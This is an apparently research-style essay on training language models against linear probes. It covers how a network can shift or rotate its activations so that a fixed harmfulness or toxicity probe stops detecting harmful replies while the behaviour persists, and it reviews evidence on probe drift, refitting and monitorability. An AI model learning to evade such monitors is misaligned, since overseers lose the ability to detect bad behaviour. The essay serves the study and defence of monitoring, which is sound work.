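Raising λ can make polite replies worthwhile, but it never makes them better than the shift, because the shift lowers the penalty by the same amount. To make polite replies the better choice, a developer has to make the shift add more to the rest of the loss or lower the penalty less. Refitting the probe to the shifted activations does the second. The toxic replies then score +2 again, so the shift no longer lowers the penalty, while polite replies keep their gain of 0.26.

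Nanda describes gradient descent as generally taking the path of least resistance. An intervention has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well on the task, but if the network has an acceptable alternative, the intervention only needs to be "more robust than that alternative is dispreferred". In the example, training favors polite replies once the penalty for a shift exceeds 0.50.

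How easily a change can be learned matters as well as the final loss, because gradient descent follows the local slope and doesn't compare finished networks. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that bad behaviour such as reward hacking probably depends on complicated circuits spread across the network, while the probe reads one direction. Rotating a single representation is easier and faster than rebuilding large circuits, so the post expects training to defeat the probe when the probe is part of the loss.

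According to the same post, the reward route should work better. If an accurate probe scores a batch of outputs, nearly all the variation in reward comes from real differences in behaviour. So if changing the behaviour and exploiting the probe's mistakes are equally easy to learn, training should change the behaviour much faster. This depends on the probe staying accurate on the new outputs that training makes common, and accuracy at the start doesn't guarantee that.

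A model cannot fit some data without learning a certain concept. Goodfire, a company that uses interpretability to shape training, argues in its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that removing the concept's known direction from every gradient will eventually fail in this case, because the model will learn a new way to express the concept.

Many developers also add an anchor, a term that keeps the trained network close to the original. The anchor in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares the two networks' output probabilities on harmless exchanges, so it penalizes changes that damage ordinary answers. But it does not penalize a shift in earlier layers if later layers correct for it and the outputs stay the same.

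Nanda worries that repeatedly refitting a probe during training puts pressure on "the property of being probeable" and will eventually produce a representation that no such probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, he thinks a developer can probably still fit a new one at the end. The commenter who listed the possible outcomes replied that a network that has so far moved its representation in linear ways will probably keep doing so. They disagree about whether an unreadable representation is easier to learn than better behaviour, and that may vary with the network and the concept.

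### Tests that tell the outcomes apart

The easiest check is to run the old probe on labelled text and measure its recall and AUC. Low recall with a high AUC indicates a shift. If the AUC has also fallen, the next step is to fit a new probe of the same kind.

That probe must be fitted after training ends, even if training already used one that kept updating. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a network to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race, as estimated from dialect, from a classifier that kept learning throughout. The classifier ended at 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same data after the network stopped changing, reached 56.0%. With a different main task, the new classifier reached 63.1%. The earlier classifier had not kept up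 with the changing network, so its low accuracy was little evidence of what the activations contained.

Where researchers look in the network also matters. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) fits a probe at the input and after every layer and reports the best result, so a representation counts as intact if it is intact at any of these points. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates the positions where a model reads a text from the position where it forms its answer, because training can reorganise the activations at the answer position while leaving those at the reading positions unchanged.

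If the retrained probe fails too, a different kind of probe, such as one that can draw curved boundaries, may still succeed. But more flexible probes need a stricter control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple probe fitted to a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what exceeds the result from that copy.

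A probe can read information that the network never uses, so researchers also need to test for causal effects. They push activations along the probe's direction, or remove the activations' component in that direction, and see whether the output changes. A change shows that the direction can affect behaviour. A lack of change is harder to interpret because, as Méloux and colleagues point out, a network may have several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so disabling one has no visible effect.

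Even with these tests, researchers still need labels for the behaviour from a source that had no part in training. Those labels should record more than whether an output is bad. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* sorted completions into eight categories and found that some networks had become less harmful partly by producing disrupted text, which would have looked like an improvement on a simple harmfulness score.

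The table below shows the pattern to expect if each outcome occurs alone. The probe columns assume that researchers run the network on the same labelled texts before and after training, so there are toxic examples to score even if the network no longer writes any.

| Outcome | Recall, old threshold | AUC, old probe | AUC, retrained probe | Another kind of probe | Pushing along the retrained w | Independent labels of new outputs |
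|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour gone, representation unchanged | High | High | High | Succeeds | May bring the behaviour back | Toxicity rare |
| Representation shifted along w | Low | High | High | Succeeds | Changes the behaviour | Toxicity as common as before |
| Representation turned to a new direction | Unreliable | Low | High | Succeeds | Changes the behaviour, while the old w has little effect | Toxicity as common as before |
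| Representation unreadable to linear probes | Unreliable | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Succeeds | Little effect | Toxicity as common as before |
| Behaviour in a form the labels miss | High for the old form | High for the old form | High for the old form | Succeeds for the old form | Uncertain for the new form | Rare by the old labels, common by broader ones |

Results will often fit more than one of these rows, for instance when toxicity falls by half and the remaining toxic replies also shift along w. If every probe fails but toxicity persists, the network may represent toxicity in a way nobody has tested for. If toxicity disappears as well, training may have removed the concept altogether, which would also make the network worse at recognising toxic text.

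An incomplete set of tests may not distinguish between two possible changes. Wehner and Fritz trained a network on pairs chosen by probe score and measured AUCs for old, held-out and retrained probes. They did not intervene on the activations, and they measured toxicity with the same text classifier that had labelled the replies used to fit the probes. They therefore could not tell whether they had eliminated toxic reasoning or whether the network still had toxic representations behind its non-toxic replies.

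### Few remaining positives

Successful training leaves few toxic replies to test the probes on. In the run where one probe picked the training pairs, 14 of 100 new replies were toxic, a rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An AUC from this sample compares 14 × 86 = 1,204 pairs of replies, but it is less precise than that number suggests. Each toxic reply appears in 86 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. If a single toxic reply drops from the top of the ranking to the bottom, the AUC falls by 1/14, or 0.071. In the results given earlier, the held-out probes scored 0.938 after the probe-picked run and 0.866 after the run that used a text classifier, a gap of 0.072, which is about the same size.

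For an AUC of 0.926, a standard approximation gives these standard errors:

| Toxic replies | Non-toxic replies | Standard error of the AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 86 | 0.049 |
| 14 | 860 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.028 |
| 140 | 860 | 0.016 |

With 14 toxic replies, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.83 to nearly 1. Having ten times as many non-toxic replies would barely narrow this range, because there would still be only 14 toxic ones. Collecting 1,000 replies at the same toxicity rate would cut the error by about two thirds. These figures cover only the variation from which replies were sampled, and retraining with a different random seed would add more.

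The toxic replies that remain after training may also be unrepresentative of the original ones. In the earlier example with averages of +2 and −2, suppose training eliminates every toxic reply that would have scored above +1 and leaves the others unchanged. About 16% of the toxic replies remain, and the probe flags only 86% of them, down from 98% before training. The probe is now less useful for this network's output, although neither the probe nor the representation of any remaining reply has changed.

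Running the network on toxic text from other sources avoids both problems. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* tested its retrained probes on 250 examples of each class from existing datasets, which gives a standard error of about 0.016 for an AUC near 0.88. But a monitor has to respond when the network is producing toxic text itself, and only the network's own rare failures can test that directly.

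## How descriptions hold up under training not aimed at them

Wehner and Fritz's results suggest that a probe might lose just as much accuracy when a network trains without targeting it as when the network trains against it. Any claim that targeting damaged a description therefore needs a baseline measurement of how far circuits, features and probes drift under ordinary training.

### Circuits

Early evidence was encouraging. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of pretraining in Pythia, a family of open language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. In one task, the model reads that John and Mary go to a store and that John gives a drink to somebody, and it has to supply "Mary". In the 160-million-parameter model, one attention head (a component that moves information between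 positions in the text) began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. The algorithm stayed the same. Its steps generally kept more than half of their possible effect on the answer in every model tested, and the heads that pick the name kept more than 70%. A description of the algorithm would therefore have stayed accurate even though a list of the heads would have gone out of date.

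In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that lets it recall which object is in which box. They then ran the same 72 heads, with the others disabled, in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B and measured faithfulness, which is the circuit's accuracy divided by the whole model's.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B circuit | Faithfulness |
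|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, low-rank update | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored about zero. The old circuit worked even better in the arithmetic models than in Llama-7B, so it was still a correct description, but it no longer accounted for everything they could do. A new search in those models found 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72.

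Both studies used simple tasks, but later work mostly agrees with them. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) argues that post-training tunes a mechanism formed in pretraining. It lists several studies in which fine-tuning reused what was already in the network, and one in which reinforcement learning raised activation intensity and spread activity over more of the network's connections. Refusal may be a harder case. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) fine-tuned three base models by different methods on matched data and compared the circuits that produce refusals. According to a summary in Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), some methods created a distinct refusal mechanism.

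### Sparse autoencoders

Tsatsos recounts that in 2024, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of Mistral-7B and applied it unchanged to the chat version. They replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived. The base autoencoder preserved 98.85% of that ability, and one trained on the chat model itself preserved 99.01%. The base autoencoder for Gemma v1 2B failed the same test; that model's weights had changed unusually much between the base and chat versions.

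Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the exercise on six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, at three depths each. Switching from web text to chat text raised the base autoencoder's share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change in text rather than the fine-tuning.

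But the features did not keep their meanings as well. Galichin and colleagues found that, on the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They also selected the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests relative to harmless ones, separately for the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. The two sets shared five features. A direction rebuilt from the chat set controlled refusal, and removing it cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1. Removing the direction rebuilt from the base set cut the share only to about 0.7.

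An autoencoder can therefore still reconstruct activations well when the names no longer describe its features accurately. A developer who penalised a feature in the chat model because of its name in the base model might be penalising something else.

Reinforcement learning seems to change fewer features. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over 13 checkpoints as it trained on mathematics. Only about ten features changed substantially, and those that grew stronger mostly concerned formatting, such as step breaks and answer delimiters. The largest change in a feature's average activation was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. However, they trained their autoencoder on activations pooled from all the checkpoints, so the result doesn't show that an autoencoder trained only on the starting model would still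 describe the later ones. Crosscoders have the same limitation because they learn one dictionary of features for both models (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*). They are good for finding what changed, but they don't test whether a description of the original model still holds after training.

### Probes

The largest test of probes is *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan fitted linear probes to Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, froze the probes, changed the models and measured the probes' AUC again. Some changes were quantization, which stores the same weights with fewer digits and involves no new objective. The others were fine-tuning with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to them. Each case below is one combination of model, probe,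 layer and update.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | Final AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The last row covers only safety training, while the LoRA row averages over safety, privacy and general instruction data, so the two rows are not directly comparable. The cases are also far from independent, because many are near-copies of the same probe on the same updated model.

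How often probes got worse depended heavily on what they detected. Across all updates, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound alarming.

In most of these failures, the information was still present but had moved. Duan retrained probes in 42 cases, which recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. He also fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using the same unlabelled prompts in both models, and ran the old probe on the mapped activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the loss or brought the AUC above 0.70. A repair without labels would be useful for a concept like deception, where labels are scarce, though nobody has shown that it works after training against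 the probe.

Retraining a probe does not always recover this much. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) tracked how well a probe could read which task a prompt had assigned to which name as a model was trained on a coding reward. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for a probe refitted at each checkpoint, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. This split is provisional, because another measurement in the same paper showed no trend for refitted probes and some of the data is not public.

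Tsatsos found that probes held up much better, despite heavier training. He trained probes to detect unsafe requests in four base models, then applied them to two successors of each: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model fine-tuned on 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1. The probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in activation space had turned by 17 to 35 degrees.

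### Why the probe studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because Tsatsos trained his probes on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming, and Duan's most stable probe also came from it.

The two also read different activations. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model answers, while Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of the raw text. *Represented but misread* suggests this difference could matter a lot. It moved probes between base and post-trained versions of six models and measured the loss in d′, the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. The average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth on the tokens of the text itself, but 0.7 to 1.9 at the last position of the prompt in the upper third of the network. A fall in d′ from 2 to 1 would cut the AUC from 0.92 to 0.76. Probes that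 read the model's own replies may drift even more. In a check on 12 cases, Duan found a loss of 0.082 on replies and 0.030 on prompts.

The starting models also differ. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the direction for truthfulness is very similar in base and post-trained models, but that the direction for refusal differs and transfers poorly. Duan's models had already learned to refuse before he fitted any probe, so his updates probably adjusted an existing behaviour rather than creating one.

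Finally, AUC can stay stable even when the scores change. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but alarming prompts from a second dataset on the base models and 38–68% on the reasoning models.

### Why drift is sometimes small

Some training barely changes a network's activations. Tsatsos left out models trained by reinforcement learning alone because their activations on each prompt had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. A probe that worked on the base model could not fail on these models, so its success would be uninformative.

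Training can also reuse existing features, as in the circuits that Prakash and colleagues studied. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mathematics dataset mainly shifted a small subset of features. This fine-tuning would have little effect on a probe that relies on the other features.

A probe may lose little performance even after a large turn. For the reasoning model based on Llama-3.1-8B, a new probe had an AUC of 0.930 and the turn was 35 degrees. The cosine formula given earlier predicts an AUC of 0.886 for the old probe, which scored 0.897. In all four reasoning models, the old probe separated the classes better than the formula predicts, so part of the turn was probably in directions that it does not read.

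Low-rank updates look as if they should help, but the evidence is mixed. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where, at the rank of 16 that Duan used, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a matrix of 3,584 by 3,584, that leaves about 115,000 numbers to train instead of 12.8 million. Whatever the input, the correction can move the matrix's output only along combinations of B's 16 columns. If those were random, they would capture on average 0.4% of the squared length of w, and the probe would barely notice. But training chooses the columns, and changes in early layers pass through all the later ones. In Prakash and colleagues' experiment, the low-rank and full versions of arithmetic training also gave almost the same faithfulness, 0.89 and 0.88.

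A description can also look stable because the test is too easy. In an exploratory post on 39 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace report that a harmfulness direction had an AUC of about 0.9 even near initialisation. When they reworded the test prompts, the AUC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the direction had mostly been picking up vocabulary. Refitting at every checkpoint has a similar weakness. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) fitted probes for 164 concepts and found a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint and 0.999 at the last, which leaves almost no room to detect a change. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that probes for predicting whether a model will answer correctly kept an AUC of 0.74 over more than two million training steps. It interprets this as a sign of an invariant property,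 but a probe that only recognised hard questions might score as well.

### The matched control

Since ordinary drift ranges from almost nothing to an unusable probe, no single figure can serve as the baseline. Each experiment needs its own control: a second run from the same weights, of the same length and on the same behaviour, that does not use the description. In the notation used earlier, with D for the description and A for its accuracy,

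targeted damage = A(D, θ without D) − A(D, θ with D)

The accuracy before training drops out because both runs start from the same network.

Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning runs come close to this design, since toxicity ended up almost equal with and without the probe in the loss. Their run with pairs chosen by a text classifier is the control for the run with pairs chosen by the probe. The targeted damage was 0.974 − 0.942 = 0.032 for the training probe and 0.957 − 0.947 = 0.010 for the held-out probes. Chance could account for much of this. When Duan repeated one safety fine-tuning with the same objective and three random seeds, the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024.

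The control network has to learn the same behaviour as the network trained with the probe, because drift depends on what a network is learning. Duan's harmfulness probes lost only 0.017 AUC under privacy training and degraded mainly under safety training. Suppose that a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, with a harmfulness probe in the loss, and the probe's AUC falls by 0.08. Compared with a control trained on privacy data, the damage from using the probe as a target would seem to be about 0.06. If a control that learned to refuse without the probe in its loss lost 0.07, the damage from targeting would be only 0.01.

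Two runs of the same length may not reach the same rate of bad behaviour, because one may learn faster. The developer can save checkpoints of the control during training and compare the runs twice, once at the same number of steps and once at the same rate of bad behaviour. The developer also needs to retrain the probe for each run. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's experiment, the refitted probe lost 0.072 although nobody had trained against it, so even a loss that remains after refitting may not have been caused by targeting.

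## Penalties sent back through fixed and retrained probes

A developer who adds a probe's score to the loss has to decide what happens to the probe while the network changes. The loss has the same form in every case:

total loss = task loss + λ · probe score

After each step on this loss, the developer can keep the probe fixed or refit it. To refit it, the developer runs the probe's labelled texts through the changed network, then either continues fitting from the last w and b (a warm-started probe) or fits a new probe from scratch. Refitting needs no new labels, because only the texts' activations have changed.

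*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* compared all three options on models that did not refuse harmful requests. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the same kind of comparison in detail.

### Fifty steps against a harmfulness probe

The researchers started the detailed experiments from Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusal mechanism they had removed. They fitted a linear probe at layer 19 on BeaverTails, a public dataset of replies labelled safe or unsafe, and counted every token of an unsafe reply as harmful.

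At each training step the network wrote replies to eight harmful and eight harmless requests, and the penalty pushed every token's score below the threshold. The anchor described earlier replaced the task loss. It used 16 harmless exchanges per step and was weighted 16 times as heavily as the probe loss for Mistral (λ = 1/16 in the formula above) and 4 times as heavily for Llama (λ = 1/4). The researchers trained only a low-rank correction to the weights, for at most 50 steps, or 800 replies.

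In the table, harmfulness is an automated score from 0 to 1 for how much usable help the replies give with harmful requests. Utility is the average accuracy on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following. For each run, the researchers considered only checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original utility and chose the one that was least harmful on a separate set of prompts.

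| Model | Probe during training | Harmfulness | Utility | AUC, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | No training | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Fixed | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Mistral | Warm-started | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | Fitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Llama | No training | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Llama | Fixed | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Llama | Warm-started | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
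| Llama | Fitted from scratch | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

Training against the fixed probe removed less than a third of the harmfulness, while training against refitted probes removed between 71% and 92%. It is unclear from the table which way of refitting is better, because each did better on one model and the scores are noisy. When the researchers scored the last Llama checkpoint again for two other tests, it got 0.20 and 0.08.

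A more complex detector was no harder to evade when it stayed fixed. The researchers also trained against a set of 16 probes that took a learned encoding of the activations as input. The set counted a token as harmless only if every probe classified it that way. Harmfulness ended at 0.67 for Mistral and 0.63 for Llama when this detector was fixed, and at 0.01 and 0.05 when it was warm-started.

### Why refitting made the difference

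In the fixed-probe runs, the probe loss went to zero while harmfulness on the researchers' main test prompts stayed above 0.40. Both classes had shifted together along −w, as described earlier, so a fresh probe could still separate them. The harmful replies began to cross to the safe side of the boundary within the first five steps, and once every token was past the margin, nothing in the loss pushed the network towards better replies.

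Refitting puts the boundary back between the classes, so the shift no longer lowers the penalty. The network can shift its activations again, and to some extent it did, since the refitted probes' weight vectors ended up as much as 90 degrees from the first one. Some of that angle may be ordinary variation, as with Wehner and Fritz's ten probes of one unchanged network. But repeated shifts move the network further from its starting point, and the anchor penalises them as soon as they disturb ordinary answers, whereas a harmless reply gets a low score from any accurate probe. This difference is probably why the behaviour changed, although the experiments did not isolate the cause.

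The shape of the penalty mattered much less. The researchers repeated the warm-started Mistral runs with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps penalizing tokens already past the margin, and got almost the same trade-off between harmfulness and utility.

### What the models wrote instead

In the selected warm-started checkpoints, at most 1% of replies to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Some replies answered a safer question, such as how to reduce taxes legally instead of how to evade them. Others appeared to comply but contained only placeholders or invented functions. Many, particularly from Mistral, were broken text that repeated a sentence or counted upwards until the reply reached its length limit.

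Mistral's score of 0.06 therefore partly reflects broken output. The utility tests could not detect this because they contain only harmless requests, which the anchor protects. That protection also kept the models from becoming overcautious, and they refused at most 6% of harmless requests that sound alarming.

The new behaviour was also easy to undo by accident. After further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against the warm-started set of 16 probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had only its ordinary safety training, from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the further fine-tuning overrode a small low-rank correction.

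The results were better for honesty. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps against warm-started probes at 16 layers, then pressured it to contradict beliefs it had stated when asked plainly. The model stayed consistent on a larger share of the 100 test items, rising from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to between 0.70 and 0.75 with sets of 16. Its replies remained coherent. For example, when asked for a social media post proving that the Earth is flat, the trained model wrote one that listed the usual arguments and rejected them.

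### Nanda's conjecture about refitting

In February 2026, Nanda published his worry about readability, along with a guess that refitting a probe, say every 100 steps, would also make the method more effective. He wanted somebody to test both intuitions.

The results fit the guess about effectiveness well. On readability, the fresh-probe AUCs in the table differ by at most 0.01 between fixed and refitted probes. Training against the sets of 16 probes lowered a fresh linear probe's AUC by 0.02 to 0.04, but nearly all of that drop also occurred when the set stayed fixed.

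There are some signs of damage, however. Each AUC in the table comes from the best layer. When each layer was tested separately, some later layers had become harder to read in the runs that fitted a probe from scratch each time. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* had reported that a fresh probe still worked at every layer. The results also depend on the test text. On replies that the original Mistral had written to the fine-tuning requests, the fresh probe's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 after training against the warm-started set of 16.

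The honesty results need a similar qualification, because probes were not dependable lie detectors on the pressure test that the researchers used to measure honesty. The AUC on that test was only 0.73 before training, and a fresh probe scored 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. On examples of instructed deception, a fresh probe had an AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, about the same as before training.

### A longer run against an updating classifier

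Elazar and Goldberg applied far more pressure in 2018, and they wanted the information to become unreadable. Their network minimised

task loss − adversary's loss

while the adversary, the classifier that kept trying to read the author's race, minimised its own loss. Both learned at once, through a layer that reverses the sign of the gradient on its way from the adversary to the network. The network was trained for 50 passes through 166,000 tweets, or about 8 million examples.

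When a network was trained to judge sentiment without an adversary, a classifier fitted afterwards recovered race from it with 64.5% accuracy. Adversarial training lowered this to the 56.0% reported earlier, removing about 59% of the accuracy above guessing. It removed 39% when the main task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. Prolonged training against a classifier that keeps updating can therefore make a property much harder to read, as Nanda feared, but here a good deal of information about the property remained. On tweets not used in training, the later classifier recovered even more, with 59.7% accuracy.

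Making the adversary stronger had uneven effects. With two adversaries, the later classifier reached 57.4% accuracy, which is worse than the result with one. Five adversaries lowered its accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the model could not learn the main task at all. Periodically restarting the adversary from random weights, the nearest equivalent to fitting a probe from scratch, did not help.

Much of the gap in readability between the two experiments could come from what the network was able to change. Elazar and Goldberg's tweets and labels were fixed, so the network could reduce the penalty only by hiding the author's race from the adversary. In the harmfulness experiments the network wrote the text on which it was penalised, so it could also reduce the penalty by writing something else. As harmful replies became rare, the penalty had less and less effect on how the network represented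 them. The probe was refitted on BeaverTails replies, which carried no penalty. If this explanation is right, readability should fall more when a developer penalises the network on a fixed body of harmful text, as Wehner and Fritz did with toxic comments and a fixed probe.

The length of training may matter just as much. The run refit the probe at every step but lasted only fifty steps, which is half of one interval in Nanda's example, and the two honesty checkpoints tested for readability came from steps 17 and 18. A strong anchor and a low-rank correction also limit how far a network can reorganise itself. A penalty at layer 19 puts no direct pressure on how later layers use the activations, or on the information in earlier layers unless the gradient changes those layers too. If a fresh probe can be trained at any layer, there are many chances to find a layer where it still works.

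A direct test would involve training models for thousands of steps under several anchor strengths, with fixed and refitted probes, then comparing fresh probes layer by layer at equal rates of harmful replies. It would also need the matched control described earlier. DPO could provide that control for Mistral, since training on 5,000 pairs of replies reduced its harmfulness to 0.11 without any probe, but the same method left Llama's at 0.59. If the fresh probes got steadily worse only in the refitted runs, Nanda's conjecture would be right and the 2026 experiments would have stopped too early.

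### When repeated refitting settles down

It isn't obvious that repeated refitting should ever come to rest. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when it does for predictors that change the data they predict. Their example is a bank that charges risky applicants more interest and thereby makes them more likely to default. In the present case the predictor is the probe, with parameters φ (its w and b), and the data are the activations z of the network after training against that probe. If P(φ) is the distribution of those activations and ℓ is the probe's own loss, each refit chooses

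φₜ₊₁ = argmin over φ of E[ℓ(z; φ)], with z drawn from P(φₜ)

A probe is stable if refitting returns the same probe. Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, the most that the distribution of activations can move per unit change in φ. The constant β limits how fast the gradient of ℓ can change as z or φ changes, and γ is the minimum curvature of ℓ in φ. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which the condition requires to be below 1.

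A one-dimensional example shows what an anchor can do. Suppose that harmful replies score +2 on average and equally common harmless ones −2, and that the probe consists only of a threshold c, refitted each time to the overall average score. The penalty pushes the harmful average towards c − 1, and the harmless average moves with it. The anchor lets the scores go only a fraction a of the way from their original position. After each refit the new threshold is then

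cₜ₊₁ = a(cₜ − 3)

Fitting an average means minimising ½(z − c)². For this loss, β and γ are both 1 and ε equals a, so the condition is a < 1.

| Refits | Threshold, a = 0.5 | Threshold, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −3 |
| 2 | −2.25 | −6 |
| 3 | −2.63 | −9 |
| Limit | −3 | None |

With a = 0.5, the threshold settles at −3 and the average for harmful replies at −1. That average is 2 above the threshold, as it was at the start, so the shift no longer helps harmful replies avoid detection. With no anchor, the activations keep shifting and the probe shifts with them indefinitely.

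A deep network may not meet the condition. The theory assumes that the same probe always leads to the same activations, but when a network continues training from its current weights, its activations also depend on every earlier probe. The sensitivity may also be very large, because the activations can jump if a slight turn of w makes a different change the easiest one. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome flips when the prediction crosses one half, so refitting alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

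The probe's loss can also break the condition. The hinge loss in the harmfulness experiments has a kink, so no finite β satisfies the smoothness assumption, and it is piecewise linear, so it has no curvature of its own. A quadratic penalty on φ would add curvature, though the probe would fit slightly worse. The network's own loss doesn't have to be convex, because the network enters the theory only through P(φ). Refitting can still succeed when the condition is broken, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. For each assumption that is dropped, there is some problem on which refitting never settles.

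Later work relaxes the requirements. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters, which suits probes whose weights differ but whose scores agree. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), a share α of the data doesn't depend on the predictor, and the limit on ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β), which is twice the original limit when α = 1/2. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) showed that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. For a probe, that would mean fitting it on activations from several saved versions of the network.

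Even a guarantee of convergence would not show how the network behaves. A probe can stop changing because the network has become harmless or because the probe can no longer detect anything. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary, whose accuracy stayed near chance for most of training, also seemed to have converged.

### A sycophancy penalty without this feedback

A developer can avoid the feedback altogether by leaving the probed network unchanged. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, put a probe inside a reward model to detect whether an answer merely flatters the user. They replaced the reward R with

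R − λS

where S is the probe's score, and set λ so that the penalty varied about 75% as much as the reward from one answer to the next. An unchanged language model, OpenChat-3.5, then wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and they kept the one with the highest score.

The measure of sycophancy was how much more often the comments became positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. This gap widened as the number of candidates grew under the plain reward from UltraRM, a reward model trained partly on human preferences, but narrowed with the penalty. No gradient passed through the probe and no weights changed in either network, so a given text always produced the same activations and the probe could not go out of date.

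A probe could still be wrong before it was used as a training target. Papadatos and Freedman found that a probe trained only on questions of opinion gave a positive sycophancy score to any agreement, including agreement with facts. They added examples in which the user was right, so that the probe would not penalise a model for agreeing that the Earth is round.

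## Probes used as rewards or to choose training examples

Papadatos and Freedman used their penalised reward to pick the best of 32 finished comments. A developer who wants the model itself to write better comments has to train it on the scores. Reinforcement learning can do this without sending a gradient through the probe.

### Two terms in the gradient

Let π(y) be the probability that a network with weights θ writes the reply y, and let r(y) be the reward for that reply, for instance the negative of its toxicity score. If the probe runs on the network being trained, both depend on θ. The expected reward is

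J(θ) = Σ π(y) · r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible replies. By the product rule, its gradient has two terms:

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) · ∇r(y)

The first term is the effect of writing different replies while the probe's reading of each reply stays the same. The second is the effect of a change in the probe's reading of the same replies.

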